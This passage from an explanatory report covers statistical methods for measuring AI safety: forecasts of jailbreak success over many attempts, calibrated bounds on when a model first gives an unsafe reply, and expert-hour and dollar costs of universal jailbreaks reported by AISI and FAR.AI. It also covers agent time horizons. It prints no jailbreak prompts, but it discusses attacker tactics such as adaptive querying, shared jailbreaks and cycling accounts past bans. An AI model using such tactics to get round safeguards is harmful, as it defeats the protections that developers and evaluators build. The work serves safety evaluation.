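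Biroli fitted both forecasting models to tests with up to 100 variations of each request and compared their forecasts with the results for up to 10,000. On average, the Beta forecasts of the share of surviving requests were off by a factor of about 1.6 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other, while Biroli's were off by about 1.2 on both. Biroli's model remained more accurate with a stricter judge and when two judges had to agree. A rising exponent would also help explain why SABER's forecasts are usually too low.

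Biroli's method needed a lot of data, however. The fit used 300 replies to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 replies per request, to forecast the outcome of 10,000 attempts. It is not yet known whether the model would do as well with SABER's 100 attempts per request.

Biroli keeps the prompts that never failed in the fit and treats them as censored. For a Llama model, leaving out prompts with too few failures to fit individually would have raised the estimated typical failure rate from about 6% to 13% per attempt.

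### Attackers who adapt

These forecasts assume that the attacker's later attempts resemble the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adjust their queries in response to the model, and Biroli excludes attacks that do so. If an attacker learns from each refusal, θ rises during the attack, and a forecast based on independent attempts will overestimate safety.

The size of the error depends on what the attacker learns. If an attacker in the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4 triples the success chance of every attempt after the hundredth, the effect on resistant prompts is much like making three times as many attempts from then on. About 7% of prompts would survive 1,000 attempts, instead of 11%. A new method that works on previously immune prompts would increase the error more, because it would change the shape of the distribution as well as how fast the attacker moves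 along the curve.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a theory of such a change. They write survival as

S(N) ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

ν corresponds to α, and μ depends on the safest prompts. Under a weak attack, some prompts remain almost perfectly safe, so μ is zero and the power law holds. A strong attack gives even the safest prompts some minimum chance of failing, so the exponential factor dominates once N is large enough.

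A short test may not reveal this factor. If every prompt has at least a 1% chance of failing per attempt, the factor reduces survival by about 10% over ten attempts, but by 63% over 100 and by more than 99.99% over 1,000. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B's survival fell much faster than a power law under strong attacks. The curve for a stronger model, which they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack.

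Biroli offers another explanation for the exponential decline. Any finite set of prompts has a hardest one. Once nearly all the others have failed, the curve follows that prompt alone, and a single prompt's survival always falls exponentially. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential decline began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

Biroli did not test the strong attacks that Halder and colleagues used, so this result does not refute theirs. A strong attack on a small set of prompts would produce an early exponential decline under either explanation. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiments with many more prompts would help show which is right. If the decline kept moving to higher attempt counts as prompts were added, the size of the prompt set would be the cause. If it stayed in place, even the safest prompts would have a real minimum chance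 of failing under the attack, and a power law fitted to weaker attacks would greatly overstate how many prompts survive.

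## Lower bounds on the number of safe responses to a prompt

SABER forecasts what share of a set of requests will eventually fail, but not when a particular new prompt will fail. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict this from the prompt's text. The time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, is the number of responses a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. For each prompt x, the method gives a lower bound L(x), which T should meet or exceed for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. If the bound is 50, the first 49 responses should be safe.

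The method is meant for ordinary use, not for jailbreaks. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an old-school joke that people would consider inappropriate today. Most answers will be harmless, but if enough users ask, one may get a joke that demeans a minority. A developer could send prompts with low bounds through more resource-intensive safety checks.

### Why a few samples per prompt are not enough

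Suppose a prompt leads to an unsafe response once in a million samples, and the tester can draw only ten. The chance of seeing an unsafe response is 0.001%. Even 100,000 such prompts, with ten samples each, would produce only one unsafe response on average.

A regression model can learn from other prompts which kinds of text tend to lead to unsafe responses. But its predictions may be systematically too high or too low, and this is hard to notice with so few observed failures. Conformal prediction methods correct such errors by comparing the model's predictions with the outcomes of held-out cases, then adjusting the predictions until they are wrong no more often than intended. This works even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model gives less useful bounds.

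Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* that conformal lower bounds already existed for patients' survival times. The new method for AI takes advantage of testers' freedom to set the sampling limit for each prompt.

### The algorithm

The method has four steps.

1. Train a model on one set of prompts to predict the probability p that a response is unsafe. If responses are independent, p determines every quantile of T. The quantile at level τ is q_τ(x) = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For p = 0.1% and τ = 10% it is 106, so the prompt has at most a 10% chance of an unsafe response before the 106th.

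2. Take a second set of n prompts, the calibration set, and give each prompt a sampling limit before generating any responses. A random draw selects the prompt with probability π. If selected, its limit is the predicted quantile at the highest level the tester will consider, up to a cap M. Otherwise its limit is zero. Sampling stops at the limit or at the first unsafe response.

3. For each candidate level τ, estimate the miscoverage, which is the share of prompts that fail before their bound. Each observed early failure counts 1/π times, to make up for the prompts that the draw left out. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by n.

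4. Choose the largest τ at which the estimated miscoverage is within the target, provided that it is also within the target at every lower level.

The bound for a new prompt is its predicted quantile at the chosen level, again capped at M. Calculating it takes one run of the trained model and no further sampling.

Each prompt's sampling limit is either zero or the full quantile because intermediate limits waste samples. If sampling stops short of a prompt's bound without producing an unsafe response, the tester cannot tell whether one would have appeared before the bound. Responses beyond the highest bound under consideration add no information. The weights are a form of inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. Analysts usually have to estimate the probabilities for these weights, but here the tester sets them and so knows them exactly.

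### A worked example

Suppose there are 200 calibration prompts and the tester will consider levels up to 20%. The trained model predicts a 20% quantile of 100 responses for half of the prompts, the riskier group, and 400 for the other half, the safer group. The tester samples a riskier prompt with probability 1/2 and a safer one with probability 1/4, so an early failure has weight 2 in the riskier group and 4 in the safer group. For a target miscoverage of 10%, the weights can total at most 20.

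| Level τ | Bound, riskier group | Bound, safer group | Early failures (riskier, safer) | Estimated miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 92 | 4, 2 | (8 + 8)/200 = 8% |
| 7% | 33 | 131 | 6, 2 | (12 + 8)/200 = 10% |
| 8% | 38 | 150 | 6, 3 | (12 + 12)/200 = 12% |
| 10% | 48 | 189 | 8, 3 | (16 + 12)/200 = 14% |

If the trained model were accurate, the 10% level would give 10% miscoverage. Here the model underestimates the risk of failure, so the method uses the lower 7% level instead. A new prompt gets a bound of 33 if its predicted risk is like the riskier group's, and 131 if it is like the safer group's.

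The sampling limits may depend on the prompt's text and the model's predictions, but not on the responses. Suppose the tester abandons a safer prompt because its first 50 responses look harmless, and that prompt would have failed at the 140th. The calculation then omits this failure, so estimated miscoverage at the 8% level falls from 12% to 10%, and the method chooses bounds of 38 and 150, which are too high. The tester may still stop at the first unsafe response, because T is then known.

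### What the guarantee covers

The sampling adds random error, so actual coverage, the share of new prompts that last at least as long as their bounds, can fall somewhat below the target. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to build the bounds,

coverage ≥ target − √((2γ² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ))

Here γ is the largest possible weight. With 19,888 calibration prompts, weights of at most 2 and δ = 5%, the subtracted term is 4.4 percentage points, so a target of 90% guarantees coverage of at least 85.6%. With the 200 prompts in the example and weights of up to 4, the term would be 74 points, and the same target would guarantee coverage of only about 16%.

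The result holds for any language model and any trained predictor. It requires prompts to be independent and new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Responses to the same prompt may depend on each other, because the proof treats each prompt's T as a single outcome. The formula for q_τ assumes independent responses, but if the responses are dependent, the bounds become less informative but keep their coverage.

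Coverage is an average over prompts, so a 90% guarantee doesn't mean that each prompt's bound has a 90% chance of holding. If one dangerous subject accounted for 10% of prompts, the bounds could fail for all of those prompts and hold for the rest, and coverage would still be 90%. Every bound would then fail for an attacker who asked only about that subject.

Davidov and colleagues also warn against assuming that coverage is still 90% among prompts selected for their especially high or low bounds. This rules out using high bounds to decide which prompts can skip safety checks. Some of those bounds will be high only because the model's prediction is wrong, and such errors may be more common among the selected prompts.

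### How to spend the sampling budget

A tester can meet a budget simply by drawing each prompt's limit at random, without looking at the prompt. The naive version of the method draws the limits from a geometric distribution. If the average limit is ten responses, only about one prompt in 34,000 gets a limit of 100 or more. When the tester assesses a bound of 100, a failure observed between a prompt's 90th and 99th response would therefore have a weight of about 34,000, and most tests would contain no such failure.

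The optimized version chooses the selection probabilities that minimize the average weight within the budget. If every prompt has the same chance c of failing before its bound, the variance of the miscoverage estimate is

(c × average weight − c²)/n

so a lower average weight makes the estimate more precise. The best selection probability is proportional to one over the square root of the prompt's limit, up to a maximum of 1. In the worked example, the safer prompts have four times the limit of the riskier ones and half the chance of selection. The expected cost is 15,000 responses, of which the safer prompts use 10,000.

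Splitting the same budget equally between the two groups would give selection probabilities of 0.75 and 0.19. The average weight would rise from 3 to 3.33, and the largest from 4 to 5.33. The optimized allocation lowers the standard error of the miscoverage estimate only from 4.0 to 3.8 percentage points, but the reduction grows when limits differ more widely.

The cap M limits each weight to M divided by the average budget per prompt (or to 1, if that is larger), so a tester who allows weights of up to 10 must set M at ten times the average budget. No bound can exceed M. For the prompt that fails once in a million responses, the true 10% quantile is 105,361, but with a budget of ten responses per prompt, the method would give a bound of at most 100. That bound is valid, but it doesn't distinguish this prompt from one that is a thousand times riskier.

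Raising the cap to 100,000 would allow weights of up to 10,000. Keeping the subtracted term in the guarantee to five percentage points would then take about 240 billion calibration prompts. The method makes good use of a small budget, but it can't replace the samples needed to demonstrate very low risk.

### Tests on simulated prompts and Llama 3.2

In the first experiment, Davidov and colleagues simulated 100,000 prompts with known failure rates. For 90% of the prompts, the rate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 responses, and for the rest it was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. They used 45,000 prompts for training and 45,000 for calibration, and aimed for 90% coverage. They repeated the calibration 20 times at each budget, with budgets ranging from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt.

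The trained model's own predictions missed the 90% coverage target. The naive allocation gave far too little coverage at small budgets and too much at large ones. An allocation that adapted to each prompt but had no cap came close to 90% at medium and large budgets, but its results varied widely between runs. The optimized version stayed close to the target and varied least. At the smallest budget, its coverage should be nearer 97%, because limiting the weights to 10 meant that no bound could exceed 100.

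The optimized bounds grew with the budget, and at the largest budgets they were similar to the true quantiles and to the bounds from a calibration with unlimited samples. In a separate comparison, the optimized version with weights of up to 100 gave much higher bounds than a capped, unoptimized version with weights of up to 10, and varied about as much.

The second experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, received the first half of each sentence and completed it. A completion counted as unsafe if Detoxify, an automated classifier, gave it a toxicity score above 0.5. The experiment took about 30 million completions, with five calibration runs at each budget and weights limited to 2.

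This time the trained model's bounds were lower than necessary. The naive allocation's coverage again missed the target at small budgets and varied widely. The optimized version's coverage was close to 90% at every budget and varied little. As the budget grew, its bounds rose above the trained model's and approached the naive allocation's.

The stated budgets cover only calibration. Training used 500 completions for each of about 49,700 prompts, or nearly 25 million in total. A budget of ten completions per calibration prompt adds only about 200,000. A developer who generated only ten completions per prompt at both stages would have a much weaker predictor, and the resulting lower bounds would probably be smaller.

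The Llama experiment also provides little evidence about the safest models. A small model completing provocative sentences produces toxic text fairly often, and the test stopped at 2,400 completions per prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the calibration works at failure rates a tester can observe, but not how informative the bounds would be for a model that fails once in a million responses.

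### Auditor errors and model updates

The guarantee concerns the first response that the automated auditor flags, whether or not it is unsafe. False alarms, which add up over repeated attempts, make the bounds too low. Missed failures are more dangerous because they make the bounds too high. If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe response and the auditor catches half of the unsafe responses, the 10% quantile appears to be 211, but the actual chance of an unsafe response before the 211th is 19%. Davidov and colleagues treated Detoxify's labels as correct because people could not label millions of completions, and they left the effect of its errors to future work.

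A model update that doubles a prompt's chance of an unsafe response affects the bounds in the same way as an auditor that misses half of the unsafe responses. A change in sampling settings or in the kinds of prompts users send can also invalidate the bounds. The developer can restore the guarantee by repeating the calibration with the new model and current prompts. Retraining the predictor is optional, because the guarantee doesn't depend on its accuracy. In the Llama experiment, calibration with ten completions per prompt took about four minutes on six graphics processors.

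*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) instead presents PROBE, a method that recalibrates after each task. PROBE predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions an AI agent will need to complete a task. Under the basic rule for a 90% target, a failed bound makes later bounds more cautious by nine times as much as a successful one relaxes them, so the adjustments cancel out when one bound in ten fails. PROBE adds weights and model estimates to account for tasks that stopped before anyone could tell whether the bound was right.

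In tests on software engineering and document retrieval, PROBE's coverage was closer to 90% than a simpler weighted method's, and its bounds were tighter. The guarantee is again an average, this time over the sequence of tasks, so good periods can offset a run of failures after an update. The guarantee also includes a correction that can be large. If every task has at least a 10% chance of being fully observed, the allowance for random error alone is about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks, at 95% confidence.

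Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest timing unsafe behavior in the same way, but their experiments time only task completion. They also assume a reliable auditor and caution that the guarantee is not a "complete certificate of system reliability or safety."

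## Expert hours and money as measures of jailbreak resistance

The forecasts and bounds described so far leave out attackers who invent new methods as they go. For these attackers, testers usually measure how many expert hours or how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak, instead of counting attempts. Both units are easy to understand, but a test of one system often yields only one such jailbreak, or none.

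### Ten minutes and seven hours

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

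Attack times also vary a lot between systems of the same age. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and gives roughly 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and five hours for another's. On a single model, jailbreaks took about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. According to the talk's summary, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off its separate filters, and the developer cannot patch the downloaded copies. An attack time therefore applies to a specific combination of model, request category and type of access.

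Newer results mostly concern cyberattacks. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic tasks. The think tank CNAS (2026), citing the model card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI wrote in its card for GPT-5.6 that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The seven-hour figure was for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended categories, so these cyber results don't show whether that trend has continued.

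### What one event per system can prove

The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the change from minutes to hours a "roughly 40-fold improvement." Another expert, or the same one on another day, might have succeeded much sooner or much later. The 40-fold figure would be correct if each attack time were instead a fixed property of its system.

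Suppose each system has a constant hazard, so that both search times are exponential. Dividing each observed time by its true mean then gives a standard exponential variable. The ratio R of two independent variables of this kind has a simple distribution:

P(R ≤ r) = r/(1 + r)

With 95% probability, R lies between 1/39 and 39. The observed ratio is 420 minutes to 10 minutes, or 42. Dividing and multiplying 42 by 39 gives a 95% interval for the true ratio of about 1.1 to 1,600. The two times barely rule out equal robustness, and they are also compatible with a thousandfold improvement.

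By the same calculation, the interval is 0.3 to 390 for Davies's two providers and 0.8 to 1,200 for the two request categories. Neither comparison alone rules out that the two targets are equally hard.

Even the lower limit of 1.1 is too favorable if AISI chose its example because the gap was striking. Among ten equally robust systems with exponential search times, the longest search would take at least 42 times as long as the shortest in about 48% of cases.

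The interval also depends on the exponential assumption. If both times followed Weibull distributions with a shape of 2, it would shrink to about 7 to 260. With a shape of 0.5, it would run from 0.03 to 64,000. We can't tell which shape is right from one time per system.

The kind of attack used on each system is better evidence of progress than the ratio. On the earlier system, AISI's tester used a vulnerability that was already public. On the later one, the tester had to develop a new jailbreak. This is evidence that biological safeguards improved, but it doesn't show by how much.

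### How testers could narrow the range

The simplest remedy is to have more people search independently. If the observed ratio of average times stayed at 42, the interval would narrow as follows.

| Successful testers per system | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| 3 | 7 to 240 |
| 5 | 11 to 160 |
| 10 | 17 to 100 |

Detecting smaller differences requires more testers. To distinguish a twofold difference from none, an evaluator would need about 17 testers to jailbreak each system. If testers share notes, the evaluator needs more of them, because they tend to find the same jailbreak at about the same time. Using the same people on both systems removes differences in skill, but they will apply what they learn on the first system to the second, so half of them should start with each.

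Evaluators should also record when every tester started and stopped, including those who found nothing. Suppose ten testers have up to eight hours each, and three succeed after two, five and seven hours. Those three averaged 4.7 hours. But all ten worked 70 hours in total, including 56 by the seven who found nothing, so under a constant hazard the estimate is 70/3, or about 23 hours per jailbreak. The log should also separate preparation from the attack itself. AISI's 10 minutes covers finding and applying a public attack, but not the work of inventing it.

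Partial progress can provide more events. A tester might log the first harmful answer, the first method that works on half of the requests, and the first that works on nearly all of them. AISI's work on Fable 5 had two such milestones, the single-turn jailbreak and its agentic extension. If a search has three stages with the same hazard, one tester provides as much information as three single events, and the interval for a ratio of 42 narrows to 7 to 240. This holds only if the stronger safeguards slow every stage by the same factor. Otherwise the evaluator has to compare the systems stage by stage, with only one event per stage.

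### Two models that broke and two that held

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures jailbreak resistance in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July 2026 with a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester specified by hand. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of requests in one or more of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

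| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Timm and colleagues define average cost as total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, the same calculation as dividing 70 hours by three. It implies that the random search cost about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. If the finds were independent, the 95% intervals for the average would be roughly $45 to $75 for Grok and $180 to $470 for Gemini, much narrower than any interval AISI's single times allow. Many combinations share parts, however, so the finds are not fully independent and these intervals are somewhat too narrow.

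The precision applies only to this toolkit. When an expert chose the combinations instead of a random search, the share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. The share for Grok was 3.5 times the share for Gemini under random search, but only 1.7 times with an expert. A single hazard ratio between the two models would therefore be wrong for at least one kind of attacker.

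Costs also depend on how the attacker confirms that a jailbreak works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 for cyber requests to Grok, which makes cyber Grok's weakest area. The technical paper also models an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and gains less from near-duplicates, which brings the cost to $206. An attacker who runs the full test on every combination pays $954. By the last two measures, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok broke. The ranking of the models is the same under all three measures.

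### What the unbroken models' $14,200 means

The paper reports a cost of more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a statistical lower bound, not the amount FAR.AI spent before giving up. The same figure appears for biological requests to Grok, although the whole random search on Grok cost only about $3,700 by the calculation above. The bound is based on the rule that if N independent trials produce no success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/N.

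A survival analysis would censor both models at the effort FAR.AI made. Each of the 1,500 combinations went through a first screen of 40 requests, so each model faced at least 60,000 attack attempts. The random search tried 1,000 combinations without success, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try at least 334 on average to succeed, with 95% confidence. Readers could make the same calculation in money if FAR.AI published the dollars it spent on each unbroken model.

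Timm and colleagues write that "an attacker will have to spend at least" $14,200, but their calculation supports only a lower bound on the average cost. If costs were exponentially distributed with a mean of exactly $14,200, one attacker in ten would succeed for less than $1,500.

The automated judges add another uncertainty because they missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology, as measured after people reviewed the disagreements. A jailbreak that worked on every biological request would thus score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judges may miss mostly borderline answers, in which case strong jailbreaks would score higher, and ten combinations did reach 75% in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it looks. Missed successes are less likely to explain the Claude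 and GPT results, because people read 100 random replies from each of the predecessors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none counted as a successful jailbreak after the final review.

FAR.AI also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. AISI's experts had used a wider range of methods and broken versions of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within hours. The two results are compatible because the hazard depends on the attacker as well as the model.

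### Effort as a clock in older security research

Computer security researchers have faced similar problems. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood et al., 1993) proposed adapting reliability methods by replacing time with the effort an attacker spends before a breach. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so calendar time is a poor measure of its security.

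*A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson, 1997) uses data from experiments in which students attacked a university computer system. It divides an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and achieve little. They then try standard methods, and breaches come quickly. Once the standard methods run out, attackers must invent new ones, and breaches become rare again. During the standard phase, the times between breaches were roughly exponentially distributed.

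The experiment supports assuming a constant hazard while attackers work through known methods, but not over a whole campaign. It also suggests that AISI's two times measure different activities. The 10 minutes were spent in the standard phase, and most of the seven hours were probably spent inventing a new attack. Blocking that one public attack on the earlier system might alone have raised its time from minutes to hours.

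For this reason, it helps to report known and new attacks separately. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that the security company ran its catalog of existing jailbreaks on Fable 5 when the model came out, and 11 worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results like these show how much an attacker can achieve with existing methods, but not how long it would take to find a new one.

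### Learning and patching

Attackers take what they learn from one system to the next, whereas the wear on one light bulb doesn't depend on what happened to other bulbs. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, AISI's team came up with more sophisticated attacks. Safeguards may have improved even if attack times stay at six or seven hours from one release to the next, because the later testers were better. An evaluator could separate the two effects by having today's testers also attack an old system, if its developer still runs the old safeguards.

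Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. An expert might start such a search in minutes and leave it running for days. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues propose measuring an attack's effort in computing operations. This would count the computation but omit the expert's work, so an attack that uses both needs both figures, or a price that covers both.

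Developers change the system during the test. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with that jailbreak addressed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its result is weak evidence about the safeguards that 0DIN attacked at launch.

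An analyst can treat each patched version as a new system and censor unfinished searches on the old version. This is safe if the patch was scheduled, but the censoring is informative if the developer patched because a tester reported being close to success.

### Sharing and many attackers

A published jailbreak can end the search for every attacker at once, whereas one patient's relapse in medical data does not cause other patients to relapse. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to discover and five minutes to apply, a hundred attackers who share it will need about nine minutes each on average, including the original search. The time to first discovery matters to a provider worried about publication, and the time per attacker matters only as long as attackers don't share what they find.

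The first discovery also comes sooner when more people are looking. If m attackers search independently, each with the same constant hazard λ, the probability that none has succeeded by time t is

S(t)ᵐ = e^(−mλt)

The mean time to first discovery is then 1/(mλ), so it falls by a factor of m. If one expert needs seven hours on average, 100 equally skilled experts need a little over four minutes. Their combined effort still averages seven hours, which is one advantage of measuring effort instead of calendar time.

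This result depends on the constant hazard. If each attacker's time to success follows a Weibull distribution of shape k, the mean time to the first success among m attackers falls by a factor of m^(1/k). If k is 2, as it might be when attackers need time to learn before they can succeed, 100 attackers shorten the search only tenfold. If k is 0.5, they shorten it by a factor of 10,000, because a large group is likely to include someone who succeeds very quickly. Real attackers differ in skill and do not work independently. Many will try the same public methods, so adding more of them may help little, while a single exceptional expert could be faster than the rest combined.

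### Safes rated in minutes

Makers of safes have long accepted that a skilled attacker will eventually get in. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing organization, gives burglary-resistant safes ratings such as TL-15 and TL-30, which mean that the safe withstood attack with a specified set of tools for 15 or 30 minutes. Only the time testers spend working on the safe counts.

A safe's TL-30 rating is a censored observation, because it shows that the safe withstood 30 minutes of attack but not how much longer it would have lasted. The rating also specifies the tools used, and buyers know not to apply it to others. AI evaluators could likewise report both the time survived and the conditions of the attack, for instance by stating that a system withstood five experts for 40 hours each, with a given level of access and a given stock of known attacks.

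A safe that resists attack for 30 minutes is good enough if the guards arrive in 20. An AI provider can likewise compare attack time with the time it needs to notice an attacker and close the account. If the mean attack time is seven hours under a constant hazard, and the provider bans each account after one hour of attack, the attacker has a 13% chance of succeeding with any one account. An attacker with 100 accounts is nearly certain to succeed if each account starts where the last one stopped. A jailbreak that works on one account will also usually work on all of them until the developer patches it, whereas a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next.

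## Reading agent success against task length as a survival curve

An AI agent can also fail without being attacked, by making a mistake during a long task. The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle is its time horizon, the time humans take to complete tasks that the agent finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the Berkeley nonprofit research group METR, introduced the measure. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so a plot of success against task length looks like a survival curve. Other researchers have fitted survival models to METR's data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, and their estimates differ by large factors.

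### Tasks timed on people

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. Each agent attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

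To these results Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time, which is the same as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The horizon at any other success rate q follows from the same curve:

T_q = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

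The curve's time axis measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may never have worked for two hours. Task times also depend on who is timed. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. Horizons vary with the kind of work too. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

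METR's records show whether a run had failed by the end of its task but not when it failed, whereas doctors following a patient can record when a relapse happens. Statisticians call records like METR's current status data. If a run succeeds, its failure time is censored at the task's length, and if it fails, the failure happened at some unknown point before then. Each task also appears at only one length, so the one-hour and eight-hour points on the curve come from different tasks, which may differ in difficulty as well as length.

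An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore reflects both which tasks an agent can do and how reliably it does them.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human task time. Then its success rate falls exponentially, and its 50% horizon is a half-life:

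S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that a long task may be a chain of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The 50% horizon therefore determines all the others. Setting S(t) equal to a success rate q and taking logarithms gives

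T_q / T₅₀ = ln q / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The ratio is about 1/7 for 90% success and 1/69 for 99%, and each further nine of reliability shortens the horizon about tenfold. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should complete 80% of tasks that take about three hours and 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes.

METR's measurements can be used to test the first prediction. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.32, but Kwa and colleagues found it 4 to 6 times shorter. Ord noted a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered it within the margin of error. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Any one of these gaps could be noise, but in every case the 80% horizon is shorter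 than a constant hazard predicts.

METR's own curve also implies a falling hazard. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the slope β is at most 1, and the hazard falls from the start.

Ord saw a much clearer departure from a constant hazard in the human data. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still completed more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict only 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time task length doubles, when it should be squared.) Ord also warned that frailty could explain the slower decline, because the data combine people of different skill.

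### Hamilton's Weibull fits

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data in a January blog post using the Weibull distribution. With shape k, the horizon ratio becomes

T_q / T₅₀ = (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

A Weibull shape parameter below 1 means that the hazard falls over the course of a task, which widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR found that 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to shape parameters between about 0.82 and 0.63.

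Hamilton's estimates agree with this. The shape parameter was below 1 for every AI model, and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters did not differ systematically. For people the shape parameter was about 0.37. With a median of 1.5 hours, this gives a 22% success rate on 12-hour tasks, very close to the result that had puzzled Ord.

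Hamilton interprets the human figure as a sign that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, whereas agents keep making errors throughout. The data cannot establish this, because no one recorded when the failures happened.

In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. Ord was convinced because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since the exponential curve is a special case of the Weibull and so can never fit better.

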